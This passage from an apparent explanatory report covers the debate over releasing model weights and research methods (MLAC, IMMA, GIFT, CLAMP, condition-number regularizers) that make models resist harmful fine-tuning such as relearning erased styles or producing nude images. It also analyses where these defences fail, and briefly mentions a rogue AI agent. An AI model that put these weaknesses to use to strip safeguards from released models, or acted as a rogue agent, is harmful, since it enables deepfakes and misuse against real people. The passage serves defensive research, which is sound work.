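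Immunizing Stable Diffusion does not protect an artist from someone who fine-tunes a different image generator, or an older copy of Stable Diffusion. Altered pictures could in principle interfere with any model trained on them, though a change that misleads one network may not mislead another. An artist might therefore reasonably want both immunized models and altered pictures.

### The case for keeping weights private

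The strongest argument for access control is that the developer can change its mind. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists what the developer of a closed model can do after release: detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses, control who has access, and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently gives up all of these options. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, was switched off in this way in June 2026, which nobody could do to the downloaded copies of GLM-5.2.

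Access control also lets a developer respond to misuse that nobody had predicted. A developer that runs the model itself can notice a new kind of misuse and block it for every user, whereas an immunized model resists the harmful uses that the developer prepared it for, and perhaps some similar ones.

Fasano and colleagues describe how restricting access also gives defenders time. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to trusted security teams, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similarly capable model. The head start lasted about five months, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

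That short interval also supports the main objection to access control. As Henderson and colleagues pointed out in 2023, restricting access works only if every developer capable of training a comparable model does the same, because attackers can use whichever model is open. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in arguing for restriction. Developers do lose controls when they release a model, though, and AISI, which has no model to sell, describes the same loss.

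### The case for releasing them

AISI also lists the benefits of open weights. People can run the model on their own computers without sending data to anyone, adapt it to particular tasks, and pay only for computing power. They can rely on it because the provider cannot change or withdraw it. Some safety research also requires the weights. Immunization research is an example, since researchers outside the developer needed a copy of Stable Diffusion to study how it responds to fine-tuning.

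Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that restricting American open models would lead companies and researchers to use Chinese ones, which are often cheaper than closed models and which users can modify. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety.

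In cybersecurity, advocates of open release argue that openness can make people safer. Moonshot says open models let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He favours wide, monitored access to closed models and more open releases. In July 2026 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse data while dealing with a rogue agent built on OpenAI technology. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that restrictions on American models would push more customers towards Chinese ones.

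Saxe accepts that attackers can remove an open model's safety training and add harmful fine-tuning, which can make the model more useful to them than a closed one. He disagrees with supporters of restriction about whether defenders gain more than attackers do.

The evidence on that is recent and still changing. In early October 2026, Nathan Lambert, a prominent defender of open models, wrote that an accidental release of Mythos's weights would have led to more attacks but not a disaster. His evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), published on 30 October, Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was "nervous about it" and doubted that "fine" had been the right word for what was coming.

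This argument about attackers and defenders does not carry over well to image models. A model that can find software flaws also helps the people who fix them, but a model that can generate sexual images of real people does not help protect them. The case for releasing such a model openly therefore rests on its other uses. This makes sexual images of real people a natural target for immunization, which, if it worked, would block the harmful use and preserve the others.

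### Using several safeguards together

A developer can combine these measures because they apply at different stages. It could remove harmful material before training, use safety fine-tuning or erasure afterwards, and then immunize the model. It could also offer the model through an API for a few months to see how people misuse it before publishing the weights under a licence.

Immunization has to come after the steps that make a model safe, because it preserves their effects. Zheng and Yeh, for example, immunized models from which ESD had already erased a style or object, to make the concept harder to relearn. Other measures address threats that immunization cannot. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* leaves out attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch and suggests controls on computing power for them.

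Immunization could be useful for closed models too. Henderson and colleagues present it as a last line of defence if the weights leak, because access restrictions no longer help then. They also wanted to give regulators a technical alternative to access restrictions. They expected regulators to turn to these restrictions if people kept adapting open models for harmful purposes, because those were the tools available.

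Combining these defences may give less protection than the number of layers suggests. After release, the only technical safeguards left are those in the weights, and an attacker can target all of them by fine-tuning. They do hinder the attacker in different ways, since data removal increases the number of examples needed and immunization makes each example less effective. But if an attacker finds settings that defeat the immunization, the same training run may also undo the safety fine-tuning and restore the missing knowledge.

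### What developers had released by late 2026

Some developers of major open-weight models combined safeguards in 2026, sometimes only briefly. In August, Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By 2 September the weights were public, and noze recorded 94,403 downloads of the main model and 441,348 of a smaller version. Moonshot relied on data removal for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

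None of these accounts describes a model with immunized weights, but they cover only a few of the year's releases, so another developer could have published one. In September 2026, Hedlin still treated "guardrails that cannot easily be stripped out" as something for American researchers to develop.

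## How does immunization against a single concept work?

A developer cannot control what an attacker does with released weights but can simulate the attack before release. In most immunization methods, the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful examples, measures how well the fine-tuning works, and adjusts the starting weights so that it works less well next time. The developer's fine-tuning procedure and data make up the simulated attacker.

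This is a bi-level optimization problem, meaning that one optimization problem contains another. The attacker looks for the fine-tuning that works best from given starting weights, while the defender looks for starting weights from which even the best fine-tuning works badly.

### The forerunner: MLAC

Henderson and colleagues designed meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC, to meet their own standard of task blocking. Other researchers had used meta-learning to find starting weights from which a network learns new tasks quickly. MLAC uses similar mathematics to find starting weights from which the network learns one particular task badly.

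The defender needs examples of the harmful task and examples of a task that the model should still do. Training then alternates between two loops. In the inner loop, the simulated attacker adds a new output layer to the current model and fine-tunes the result on harmful examples for $K$ steps. In the outer loop, the defender measures the harmful loss after each of those steps, on a separate batch of examples, and updates the starting weights:

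$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \left( \ell_d - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_h^{k} \right)$$

Here $\ell_d$ is the loss on the harmless task, $\ell_h^{k}$ is the harmful loss after $k$ steps of the simulated attack, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Because of the minus sign inside the brackets, each update lowers the harmless loss and raises the harmful losses. The outer loop also tunes the attacker's learning rate and the starting values of its output layer to make the attack more effective, since the defender might otherwise learn to resist only weak attacks.

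When a question has only two possible answers, the defender can produce a high loss without stopping the attacker. A model that always gives the wrong answer has a very high loss, but the attacker can get every answer right by reversing its outputs. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker optimally rescale or reverse the model's outputs before they measure the loss. This improved the blocking slightly.

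Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The harmful task was the gender identification described earlier, and the harmless one was identifying each person's profession from the same biographies. After 50,000 outer steps, they tested the model against a much more persistent attacker than the one simulated in training. This attacker made 50 attempts, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and which layers to leave unchanged, and kept the best result. It could compare its attempts on the same biographies that the researchers used for scoring, which a real attacker could not do. The researchers ran the whole search six times with different random subsets of the data.

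The attackers gained almost nothing from the pretrained model, as task blocking requires. With every amount of data, they identified gender about as well as they could have by starting from random weights.

Simulating the fine-tuning was essential to this result. The researchers also tried adversarial censoring, an older technique that removes information about gender from a model's internal features without simulating fine-tuning. It made no visible difference once the attacker had fine-tuned the model. With 16 simulated steps, MLAC kept the attacker's performance close to the random baseline, even though the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps.

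The evidence on harmless use is weaker. The blocked model learned to identify professions from a few examples better than ordinary BERT-tiny did, but MLAC had already trained it on that task. Henderson and colleagues left open whether such a model could still learn harmless tasks it had not been trained on. They also tested only one harmful task, on a model thousands of times smaller than GPT-3.

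### How IMMA immunizes an image generator

Zheng and Yeh applied the same idea to Stable Diffusion. Their method, IMMA, solves this problem:

$$\max_{\theta \in S} \; L_A(x_I, c'; \theta, \phi^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} \; L_A(x_A, c'; \theta, \phi)$$

- $L_A$ is the loss that the attack method $A$ minimizes. For DreamBooth or LoRA, this is essentially the noise-prediction loss.
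- $c'$ is the prompt for the harmful concept, in numerical form.
- $\phi$ stands for the numbers that the attack changes, such as a LoRA correction or the new "word" in Textual Inversion.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $S$ is the part of them that the defender may change.
- $x_A$ and $x_I$ are two batches of pictures of the concept. The simulated attacker trains on the first, and the defender measures the result on the second.

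The part on the right is the attack, which makes the loss as low as possible. The part on the left is the defence, which chooses weights that leave the loss high even after that attack. Solving the problem exactly would mean running a complete fine-tuning job after every small change to the weights, which would take far too long. Zheng and Yeh approximate it by repeating a short cycle:

1. Draw the two batches at random from the defender's pictures.
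2. Let the simulated attacker take one gradient step on the first batch, continuing from where it stopped in the previous cycle.
3. If the attack has changed any of the model's own weights, copy the new values into the model.
4. Take one defender's step on the second batch, uphill instead of downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta L_A(x_I, c'; \theta, \phi)$$

The defender's step changes only the cross-attention layers. Zheng and Yeh chose these layers because they connect the name of a concept with its appearance. These layers also changed the most when Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned a whole network.

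A thousand cycles with one picture at a time take six minutes on one data-centre graphics processor, about as long as the attack itself. The developer has to do this only once, so computing time is not a serious obstacle to protecting a single concept.

### Why raising the loss is not enough

Raising the model's loss on pictures of the harmful concept can fail as a defence if it doesn't account for the attacker. A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, illustrates why. Its output is $ab$ and the attacker wants an output of 3, so the loss is $(ab-3)^2$. The attacker can change only $b$, which starts at 2, with a learning rate of 0.1. The defender sets $a$, which was originally 1.

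| Value of $a$ | Loss before the attack | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| −1 | 25 | 16 | 6.55 | 0.29 |

Setting $a$ to 0 is a better defence than setting it to −1, even though −1 gives a higher loss before the attack. At −1, the attacker would undo nearly all of the damage in ten steps, whereas at 0, changing $b$ has no effect on the output, so the attacker makes no progress. The defender can find this out only by simulating several steps, because −1 still looks better after one.

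This helps explain why the simulated attacker in IMMA continues each cycle from where it stopped in the previous one. Over 1,000 cycles it takes 1,000 consecutive steps, although the defender computes only one per cycle. When Zheng and Yeh restarted the attacker in each cycle, DreamBooth taught the immunized model the target concept. The same happened when they left out the step that copies the attacker's changes into the model.

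Another drawback of simply raising the loss is that the loss has no upper limit. In the toy model, setting $a$ to −10 raises it to 529. In a real network, the weights that draw the harmful concept also help to draw everything else, so continuing to push them does widespread damage. This is probably why the model in Zheng and Yeh's check could no longer learn to draw a purse properly after they had raised its loss on a wooden pot.

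The toy model also shows a limit of simulation, because the defender's choice works only if the real attacker leaves $a$ unchanged. If the attacker can change $a$ as well as $b$, a single step from $a=0$ moves $a$ to 1.2 and cuts the loss from 9 to 0.36.

### Relearning erased styles and objects

Zheng and Yeh's first tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 models from which ESD had already erased an artist's style or a kind of object. For each concept, they used the original model to generate 20 pictures for immunization and 20 different ones for the attack. They fine-tuned the erased model with LoRA, both with and without immunization, for up to 20 passes over the attack pictures.

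Immunization reduced the similarity to the target for all eight artists on all three scores:

| Artist | SGR by LPIPS | SGR by CLIP | SGR by DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent van Gogh | 17.6% | 4.8% | 18.4% |
| Pablo Picasso | 28.1% | 4.6% | 21.8% |
| Tyler Edlin | 28.7% | 5.9% | 26.1% |
| Kelly McKernan | 23.3% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Kilian Eng | 26.8% | 4.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Monet | 31.1% | 7.3% | 31.5% |
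| Thomas Kinkade | 18.5% | 9.4% | 39.6% |
| Kirbi Fagan | 16.2% | 1.2% | 15.1% |

These values average 23.8% by LPIPS, 5.9% by CLIP and 24.1% by DINO, slightly above the averages in Zheng and Yeh's text. The artists' ranking depends on the score. Kinkade's style is the best protected of the eight by DINO but the third worst by LPIPS. The gap between the two models stayed fairly steady throughout the 20 passes, so the attacker was not obviously catching up.

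It is hard to tell from such percentages whether a picture would still pass for a Monet. Zheng and Yeh therefore showed 30 people four reference pictures and then two pictures from fine-tuned models, one immunized and one not, and asked which was closer to the references in content and quality. All 30 chose the picture from the un-immunized model in every comparison. This confirms that immunization visibly worsens the attacker's results, but the answers do not show whether the immunized model's pictures were failed imitations or blurry but recognizable ones.

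The results for objects are easier to interpret, because an image classifier can judge whether a picture shows the right thing. Zheng and Yeh erased and immunized ten kinds of object, one per model, and had the classifier check 500 pictures from each model. After erasure, the classifier recognized the target object in 1.3% of pictures. Three passes of LoRA fine-tuning raised this to 45.5% without immunization, but only to 2.2% with it.

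The price was the drop in accuracy on other objects mentioned earlier. Both the protection and the damage varied a lot from one object to another:

| Target object | Target relearned, without IMMA | Target relearned, with IMMA | Other objects, before IMMA | Other objects, after IMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 80.2% | 0.4% | 64.9% | 57.6% |
| Parachute | 91.0% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 58.9% |
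| Church | 73.4% | 11.8% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| Garbage truck | 40.8% | 7.6% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| Cassette player | 2.0% | 0.2% | 72.0% | 46.4% |
| Average of all ten | 45.5% | 2.2% | 70.6% | 49.3% |

Immunizing against French horns came close to what a developer would want, giving almost complete protection and lowering accuracy on other objects by about seven points. Immunizing against garbage trucks protected less well and more than halved accuracy on everything else. There was little need to immunize against cassette players, because fine-tuning hardly restored that concept even without immunization, yet the immunized model lost a third of its accuracy on other objects.

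Some damage of this kind is likely, because nothing in IMMA's objective rewards the model for drawing other things well. To preserve other abilities, MLAC includes a loss on a harmless task in its objective, whereas IMMA relies on training only some layers for a limited time.

Zheng and Yeh also immunized a model from which ESD had erased nudity. To simulate an attack, they fine-tuned the model with and without immunization on 50 explicit pictures, then tested both versions on 251 other prompts. Immunization halved the amount of detected nudity after fine-tuning, from about 40% of the original Stable Diffusion's level to about 20%. For a developer who wants no sexual images at all, this is a much weaker result than the one for objects.

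### Personalization

Someone who wants fake pictures of a classmate needs the model to learn a face it has never seen. Developers can't erase such a face in advance, so Zheng and Yeh also immunized ordinary Stable Diffusion against learning new subjects. They used ten sets of four to six photographs, with each set showing a particular place or thing, such as a castle, a car or a purse. The simulated and real attackers used different made-up words for the subject, because a developer can't know which word an attacker will choose.

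| Attack | Average SGR by CLIP | Average SGR by DINO | Subjects with a negative SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 9.1% | 36.6% | None |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | 6.6% | 27.7% | None |
| DreamBooth | 2.3% | 12.0% | Chair, lighthouse |

Protection was weaker against attacks that could change more of the model. DreamBooth with LoRA, which changes only the cross-attention layers, ranked between the other two attacks. This pattern fits the toy model, in which the defence depended on a weight that the attacker did not change, although other differences between the attacks could also contribute.

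The values for the chair and the lighthouse may be negative because DreamBooth failed to learn either subject even without immunization, as pictures in Zheng and Yeh's supplement suggest. If so, the SGR compares two failed attempts, and the small difference between them is weak evidence of whether immunization helped or hindered the attacker. Without those two subjects, DreamBooth's averages rise to 4.1% by CLIP and 17.7% by DINO, still the lowest of the three attacks.

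The 30 participants again chose the pictures from the un-immunized models every time. The supplement also shows examples of IMMA stopping DreamBooth with LoRA from reproducing particular people's faces. These cases are closer to the misuse people worry about, but Zheng and Yeh present them only as sample pictures.

Zheng and Yeh compared IMMA with MIST, the picture-altering tool for artists. Against Textual Inversion, most participants judged that MIST had spoiled the attacker's results for seven of the ten subjects. MIST stopped working when the attacker compressed the altered pictures as JPEG files, and it did not stop DreamBooth. IMMA still worked with compressed pictures, but Zheng and Yeh had included such pictures in the immunization, so the defender knew about the compression in advance.

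In another test, the simulated attacker used DreamBooth and the real one used Textual Inversion, or the other way round. The example pictures suggest that IMMA still worked in both cases. This is encouraging because a developer cannot know which method an attacker will use, but the two methods are similar, since both train on the same kind of photographs with much the same loss.

Each of these models was immunized against one concept. Zheng and Yeh write that their method and experiments "focus on the immunization of a single concept", and they add only a preliminary trial with three concepts.

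### GIFT: repairing the damage along the way

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) designed *GIFT* mainly to prevent this damage to other concepts. They kept the two-level structure but changed what each level does, and they did not simulate an attacker. The lower level trains the whole image network on harmless pictures with the ordinary noise-prediction loss. The upper level then changes the cross-attention layers to make the model worse at the harmful concept.

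The upper level raises the loss on harmful pictures directly, which had ruined the model when Zheng and Yeh tried it alone. In GIFT, frequent training on harmless pictures limits the damage. But a high loss on the model's output does not guarantee that the model has forgotten the concept. The earlier layers may still contain everything needed to draw it, so an attacker would only have to repair the last part of the calculation. Abdalla and colleagues therefore add a second term, which they adapted from a defence for language models:

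$$L_{\text{immunize}} = L_{\text{max}} + \beta \sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{MSE}\left(z^{(j)}, \epsilon^{(j)}\right)$$

$L_{\text{max}}$ is the noise-prediction loss on harmful pictures with its sign reversed, so lowering $L_{\text{max}}$ raises that loss. $z^{(j)}$ is the output of layer $j$ when the model processes a harmful picture, and $\epsilon^{(j)}$ is random noise with the same average and spread. MSE is the mean squared difference between them, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the MSE term. Minimizing this term makes the inner layers' outputs for the harmful concept close to noise, so they keep less information about it.

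Abdalla and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for alternating between the two levels instead of adding their losses together. Let $\psi$ be the cross-attention weights, $L_P$ the loss on harmless pictures, $L_I$ the immunization loss, and $\alpha_P$ and $\alpha_I$ the two learning rates. One harmless step followed by one immunization step gives approximately:

$$\psi'' \approx \psi - \alpha_P \nabla L_P - \alpha_I \nabla L_I + \alpha_P \alpha_I \nabla^2 L_I \, \nabla L_P$$

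Adding the losses would give only the first three terms on the right. The last term appears because the immunization step starts from weights that the harmless step has already moved, so its gradient is slightly different. $\nabla^2 L_I$ is the curvature of the immunization loss, meaning how fast its gradient changes. Abdalla and colleagues argue that this correction keeps the immunization steps from undoing the harmless ones. The term includes the product of two learning rates, which are usually small, so its effect in any one step must be slight. Much of the benefit may come from the harmless training itself, which IMMA does not have.

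GIFT was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects, ten artists' styles and pornographic images. A separate model was immunized against each object, using 500 harmless pictures to preserve the model's other abilities. When the attacker used DreamBooth, GIFT protected the target objects somewhat less than IMMA did, with similarity scores generally between those of IMMA and an undefended model. But GIFT models could learn harmless objects almost as well as the undefended model, whereas IMMA models did much worse.

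In the test with Van Gogh's style, which tracked the attack over time, a model with only ESD relearned the style by step 100, while the IMMA model produced pure noise throughout. The GIFT model resisted until about step 600. It then began to produce close copies of the attacker's training pictures, but it still could not generate a cat in Van Gogh's style.

Whether that counts as protection depends on the harm. An attacker who wants new paintings in an artist's style gains little from copies of pictures they already have. The same is probably true of deepfakes, where the attacker wants to place a person in situations that no photograph shows. Still, the result means the attacker's fine-tuning had started to work, so GIFT delays relearning instead of preventing it.

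Abdalla and colleagues found that IMMA blocked the relearning of pornographic images but damaged harmless fine-tuning, while GIFT blocked it with less damage. When they combined IMMA with ESD, the model neither resisted the attack nor learned harmless concepts well. In an earlier test by Zheng and Yeh, the same combination halved the nudity that came back. The two tests used different images and different versions of Stable Diffusion, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

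After immunization, the researchers trained a GIFT model for another 1,000 steps on ordinary scenes, such as a barn in front of mountains. This improved its harmless pictures, as they expected, but it also made the model more resistant to relearning pornography, for reasons that are still unexplained.

GIFT also resisted a LoRA attack on an object, although its immunization had not simulated LoRA. This supports the idea that a defender doesn't need to simulate the attacker, at least for attacks of this kind. However, Abdalla and colleagues studied only one concept at a time, and they warn that the quality of harmless pictures may drop when they look like the harmful ones.

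### CLAMP: limiting the whole attack

In GIFT's Van Gogh test, a model that seemed safe at step 500 was no longer safe at step 1,000, which shows why the length of an attack matters. In *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods prepare models for only short attacks, while real users often fine-tune for thousands of steps. Their method, CLAMP, is designed to limit the attacker's progress however long the attack lasts.

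It does this by making the attacker's steps shrink. Suppose that after $K$ simulated steps the latest step has length $u$, and every later step is at most $c$ times as long as the one before, where $c$ is less than 1. The rest of the attack can then cover at most this distance:

$$u + cu + c^2u + \dots = \frac{u}{1-c}$$

If $u$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.9, the attacker can move no more than 10 further units, even in a million steps. If $c$ is 0.5, the limit is 2. The defender can use this distance and the steepness of the loss to calculate the most the attacker could still gain.

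Shrinking steps stop an attack only if their total length is less than the distance to the target. In the earlier model with one weight and the loss $(w-3)^2$, each step is 0.8 times as long as the last. An attacker who starts at $w=2$ takes a first step of 0.2, so the steps add up to $0.2/(1-0.8) = 1$, which is the full distance to the target at $w=3$.

According to Papernotes' summary of the same title, the immunization loss in CLAMP therefore has four parts. One keeps the attacker's predicted total gain small, and another keeps $c$ below 1. The third makes the loss curve sharply in the directions the attacker takes, so that a step of ordinary size achieves little. The fourth keeps the harmful loss high at the start, because the defender could otherwise reduce the attacker's possible gain by making the model already good at the harmful task. CLAMP also trains on the model's original task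 to preserve its normal abilities. To save computation, it estimates curvature by changing the weights slightly and measuring the effect.

Papernotes reports an SGR of 26.7% for CLAMP on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for harmful concepts, compared with 4.6% for IMMA. CLAMP's protection did not fade during a longer attack, with an SGR of 25.2% after 5 passes over the attacker's data and 28.6% after 35. For harmless concepts, where a lower SGR is better, CLAMP scored 7.7% and IMMA 13.9%. On these figures, IMMA interfered more with harmless fine-tuning than with harmful fine-tuning.

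These numbers are second-hand, and the summary does not specify the similarity score. They also fit poorly with Abdalla and colleagues' Van Gogh test, in which IMMA reduced the attacker's pictures to noise, whereas Papernotes reports that IMMA models could still produce recognizable shapes. IMMA may be quite sensitive to its settings or to the choice of concept, as the different results for the French horn and the garbage truck also suggest.

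CLAMP has a similar advantage during long attacks on image classifiers. In one test, the harmful task was recognizing car models. CLAMP's SGR was 29.4% after 10 passes and 24.5% after 50. With the condition-number method of Zheng, Bai and colleagues, SGR fell from 7.9% to 1.6%.

The limit on the attacker's progress is not guaranteed, because the factor $c$ depends on the attacker's learning rate and fine-tuning method as well as on the released weights, and CLAMP estimates $c$ only near the path of the simulated attack. An attacker who takes much larger steps may leave the region where the calculation holds. Li and colleagues found in November 2026 that IMMA and CLAMP are much less effective when the real attacker differs from the simulated one.

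CLAMP's objective includes a single harmful loss, and the tests that Papernotes describes use one harmful dataset per model. A dataset can be broad, such as the one covering 196 types of car, but the defender treats it as one task and has examples from every part of it.

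## Why can protection against one concept leave another open?

A defence that slows fine-tuning on one concept can leave another as easy to learn as before, or even easier. The condition-number theory of Zheng and colleagues, which covers only a very simple attack, shows how this can happen. Small matrices are enough to follow the argument.

### Training one layer on fixed features

The attack is linear probing, in which the attacker trains only one new layer on the network's outputs, called features. Reusing a network this way takes little compute and is useful when there are too few examples to train a whole one.

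For the theory, Zheng and colleagues assume that the network is linear too, so it just multiplies each input by a matrix $\theta$. If $X_H$ contains the harmful inputs, one per row, and $y$ contains the answers the attacker wants, the attacker looks for the weights $w$ that minimize this loss:

$$L(w) = \left\| X_H\,\theta\, w - y \right\|_2^2$$

The defender chooses $\theta$ before release, and the attacker can change only $w$.

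How quickly gradient descent finds the best $w$ depends on how sharply the loss curves in different directions. A matrix called the Hessian contains this information. Apart from a constant factor, it is:

$$H_H(\theta) = \theta^\top K_H\,\theta, \qquad K_H = X_H^\top X_H$$

$K_H$ is the covariance matrix of the harmful data, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. For example, if $K_H$ is diag(4, 1), the matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the data have four times as much variance along the first axis as along the second. The network changes this pattern. If $\theta$ stretches an axis by a factor of 2, the curvature along that axis quadruples.

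The condition number $\kappa$ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. Suppose the curvature is 16 in one direction and 1 in another. The attacker needs a learning rate small enough for the steep direction, because longer steps would overshoot there and make the loss grow. At a learning rate of 1/16, one step removes the whole error in the steep direction but only a sixteenth of the error in the flat one. A standard result for gradient descent covers the general case:

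$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|w_0 - w^*\|^2$$

Here $w_0$ is the attacker's starting point, $w_t$ is the position after $t$ steps, and $w^*$ is the best solution. When $\kappa$ is 1, the right-hand side is zero after one step. When $\kappa$ is 16, the bound guarantees only that each step removes a sixteenth of the remaining squared distance.

### Raising one condition number and lowering another

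The defender wants a large condition number for the harmful data and a small one for the benign data, whose covariance matrix is $K_P$. Both Hessians contain the same $\theta$, so one matrix has to do both jobs. Zheng and colleagues train $\theta$ on the ordinary loss for the benign task plus two penalties, called regularizers:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{well}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_{\max}^2 - \overline{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}} = \frac{2}{\overline{\sigma^2} - \sigma_{\min}^2}$$

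The $\sigma$ values are curvatures, and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average of their squares. $\mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}$ applies to the benign Hessian. It is zero when all the curvatures are equal, so minimizing it evens them out. $\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}$ applies to the harmful Hessian and shrinks as the smallest curvature falls further below the rest, from 0.27 for curvatures of 4 and 1 to 0.016 for 16 and 1.

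Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough step on either regularizer, with a correction for the data's covariance, moves the condition number it targets in the intended direction. The proof treats the two regularizers separately, but each actual update combines them with the benign loss. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold for the combined update, so the defender has to find a suitable balance between the terms.

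The combination worked well on handwritten digits, where each task was to recognize one particular digit. It made the harmful task relatively harder in all 90 possible pairings of a harmful digit with a different, benign one. On average, the harmful condition number rose 6.3-fold and the benign one fell to 15% of its original value. Optimizing the condition numbers directly, without the regularizers, failed for 32 pairs, and a version of IMMA succeeded for only one.

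The researchers then tried the method on two real networks, ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT), which the theory does not cover. The benign task was classifying images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which both networks had already learned to do. The harmful task was either recognizing car models or guessing the country where a photograph was taken. They changed only the last part of each network.

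| Network and harmful task | Harmful condition number | Benign condition number | Relative immunization ratio | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 3.5 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet18, countries | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 8.7 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| ViT, cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 34.5 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 41.3 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

These changes are relative to the same network before immunization. Each column is an average over three runs, so the ratios do not exactly match those calculated from the two columns before them. Because of memory limits, the researchers estimated the condition numbers from random groups of 100 pictures.

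The method worked much better on the ViT, which also gained a little accuracy on ImageNet. The ResNet18 results are modest. When $\kappa$ is large, the number of steps in the convergence bound grows roughly in proportion to it, so a 2.4-fold rise means about 2.4 times as many steps, which would be a small obstacle for an attacker who trains only one layer. Still, the method was more selective than the alternatives. Using $\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}$ alone raised the ViT's harmful condition number 69-fold in the country test, but also raised the benign one 64-fold.

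Each of these models had one harmful task and one benign task, as in the formal definition. Neither the definition nor the training objective puts any condition on a second harmful task.

### The limit that the data set

The attacker's answers $y$ do not appear in the Hessian, and the method needs only the harmful inputs. In this theory, two tasks with the same inputs therefore have the same condition number, even if their answers differ. One example is Henderson and colleagues' pair of tasks, identifying a person's gender and identifying their profession from the same biographies. MLAC obstructed one of these tasks and preserved the other, using a nonlinear network and a loss that included the answers, so the condition-number theory does not describe every way of immunizing a model.

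In the theory, the two datasets limit how far apart the harmful and benign condition numbers can be. The bound below can be derived in a few lines from the Hessian formula given by Zheng and colleagues, though it does not appear in their paper.

Take any direction $v$ in which the attacker might change $w$, and let $u = \theta v$. The harmful curvature along $v$ is $u^\top K_H u$, and the benign curvature is $u^\top K_P u$. Their ratio is:

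$$r(u) = \frac{u^\top K_H\, u}{u^\top K_P\, u}$$

This ratio compares how much the harmful and the benign data vary in the direction $u$. The defender's choice of $\theta$ affects which $u$ corresponds to which $v$, but it cannot change the ratio for a given $u$. Let $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest values of $r$. The largest harmful curvature is then at most $r_{\max}$ times the largest benign one, and the smallest harmful curvature is at least $r_{\min}$ times the smallest benign one. Dividing gives:

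$$\kappa(\text{harmful}) \;\le\; \kappa(\text{benign}) \cdot \frac{r_{\max}}{r_{\min}} \;=\; \kappa(\text{benign}) \cdot \kappa\!\left(K_P^{-1/2} K_H K_P^{-1/2}\right)$$

The matrix in the last term is the harmful covariance after a rescaling that makes the benign data vary equally in all directions. The derivation assumes that $\theta$ is invertible and that both datasets have some variance in every direction.

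If the harmful and benign data have the same covariance, $r$ is 1 everywhere and the last factor is 1, so the harmful condition number cannot exceed the benign one. The same argument works with the two datasets swapped, so the two numbers must be equal. The defender therefore cannot make the harmful task harder without making the benign task equally hard. If something similar were true of image generators, it would be a serious problem for defences against deepfakes, because portraits of a classmate who has not consented probably vary in much the same way as portraits of a consenting friend.

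When the covariances of the harmful and benign data differ, the defender can provide some protection. For a single harmful dataset, the defender can always reach the bound by stretching the data along the right axes. The relevant directions are those in which the harmful data vary least and most relative to the benign data.

Zheng and colleagues express a similar idea in terms of angles between the main directions of the two datasets. They write that if these directions align perfectly, no $\theta$ can maximize one condition number while minimizing the other. Immunization can still be possible in that case. Suppose the benign covariance is diag(4, 1) and the harmful one is diag(2, 1), so both datasets vary most along the same axis. With $\theta$ = diag(1/4, 1), the benign condition number stays at 4 and the harmful one rises from 2 to 8. This works because the harmful data have half the variance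 of the benign data along the first axis and the same variance along the second, which gives a factor of 2 in the bound.

### Two concepts in conflict

A toy example, also not from the paper, has two harmful concepts and two-dimensional data. The benign data vary equally in both directions, so $K_P$ is the identity matrix. Concept 1 has covariance diag(4, 1) and concept 2 has diag(1, 4). If $\theta$ leaves the data unchanged, the condition number is 1 for the benign task and 4 for each concept.

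The bound keeps both concepts' condition numbers at or below 4 unless the benign condition number rises above 1. Immunization is therefore impossible here under the strict requirement that the benign task become no harder. Suppose the defender relaxes this requirement and lets the benign condition number rise to 4.

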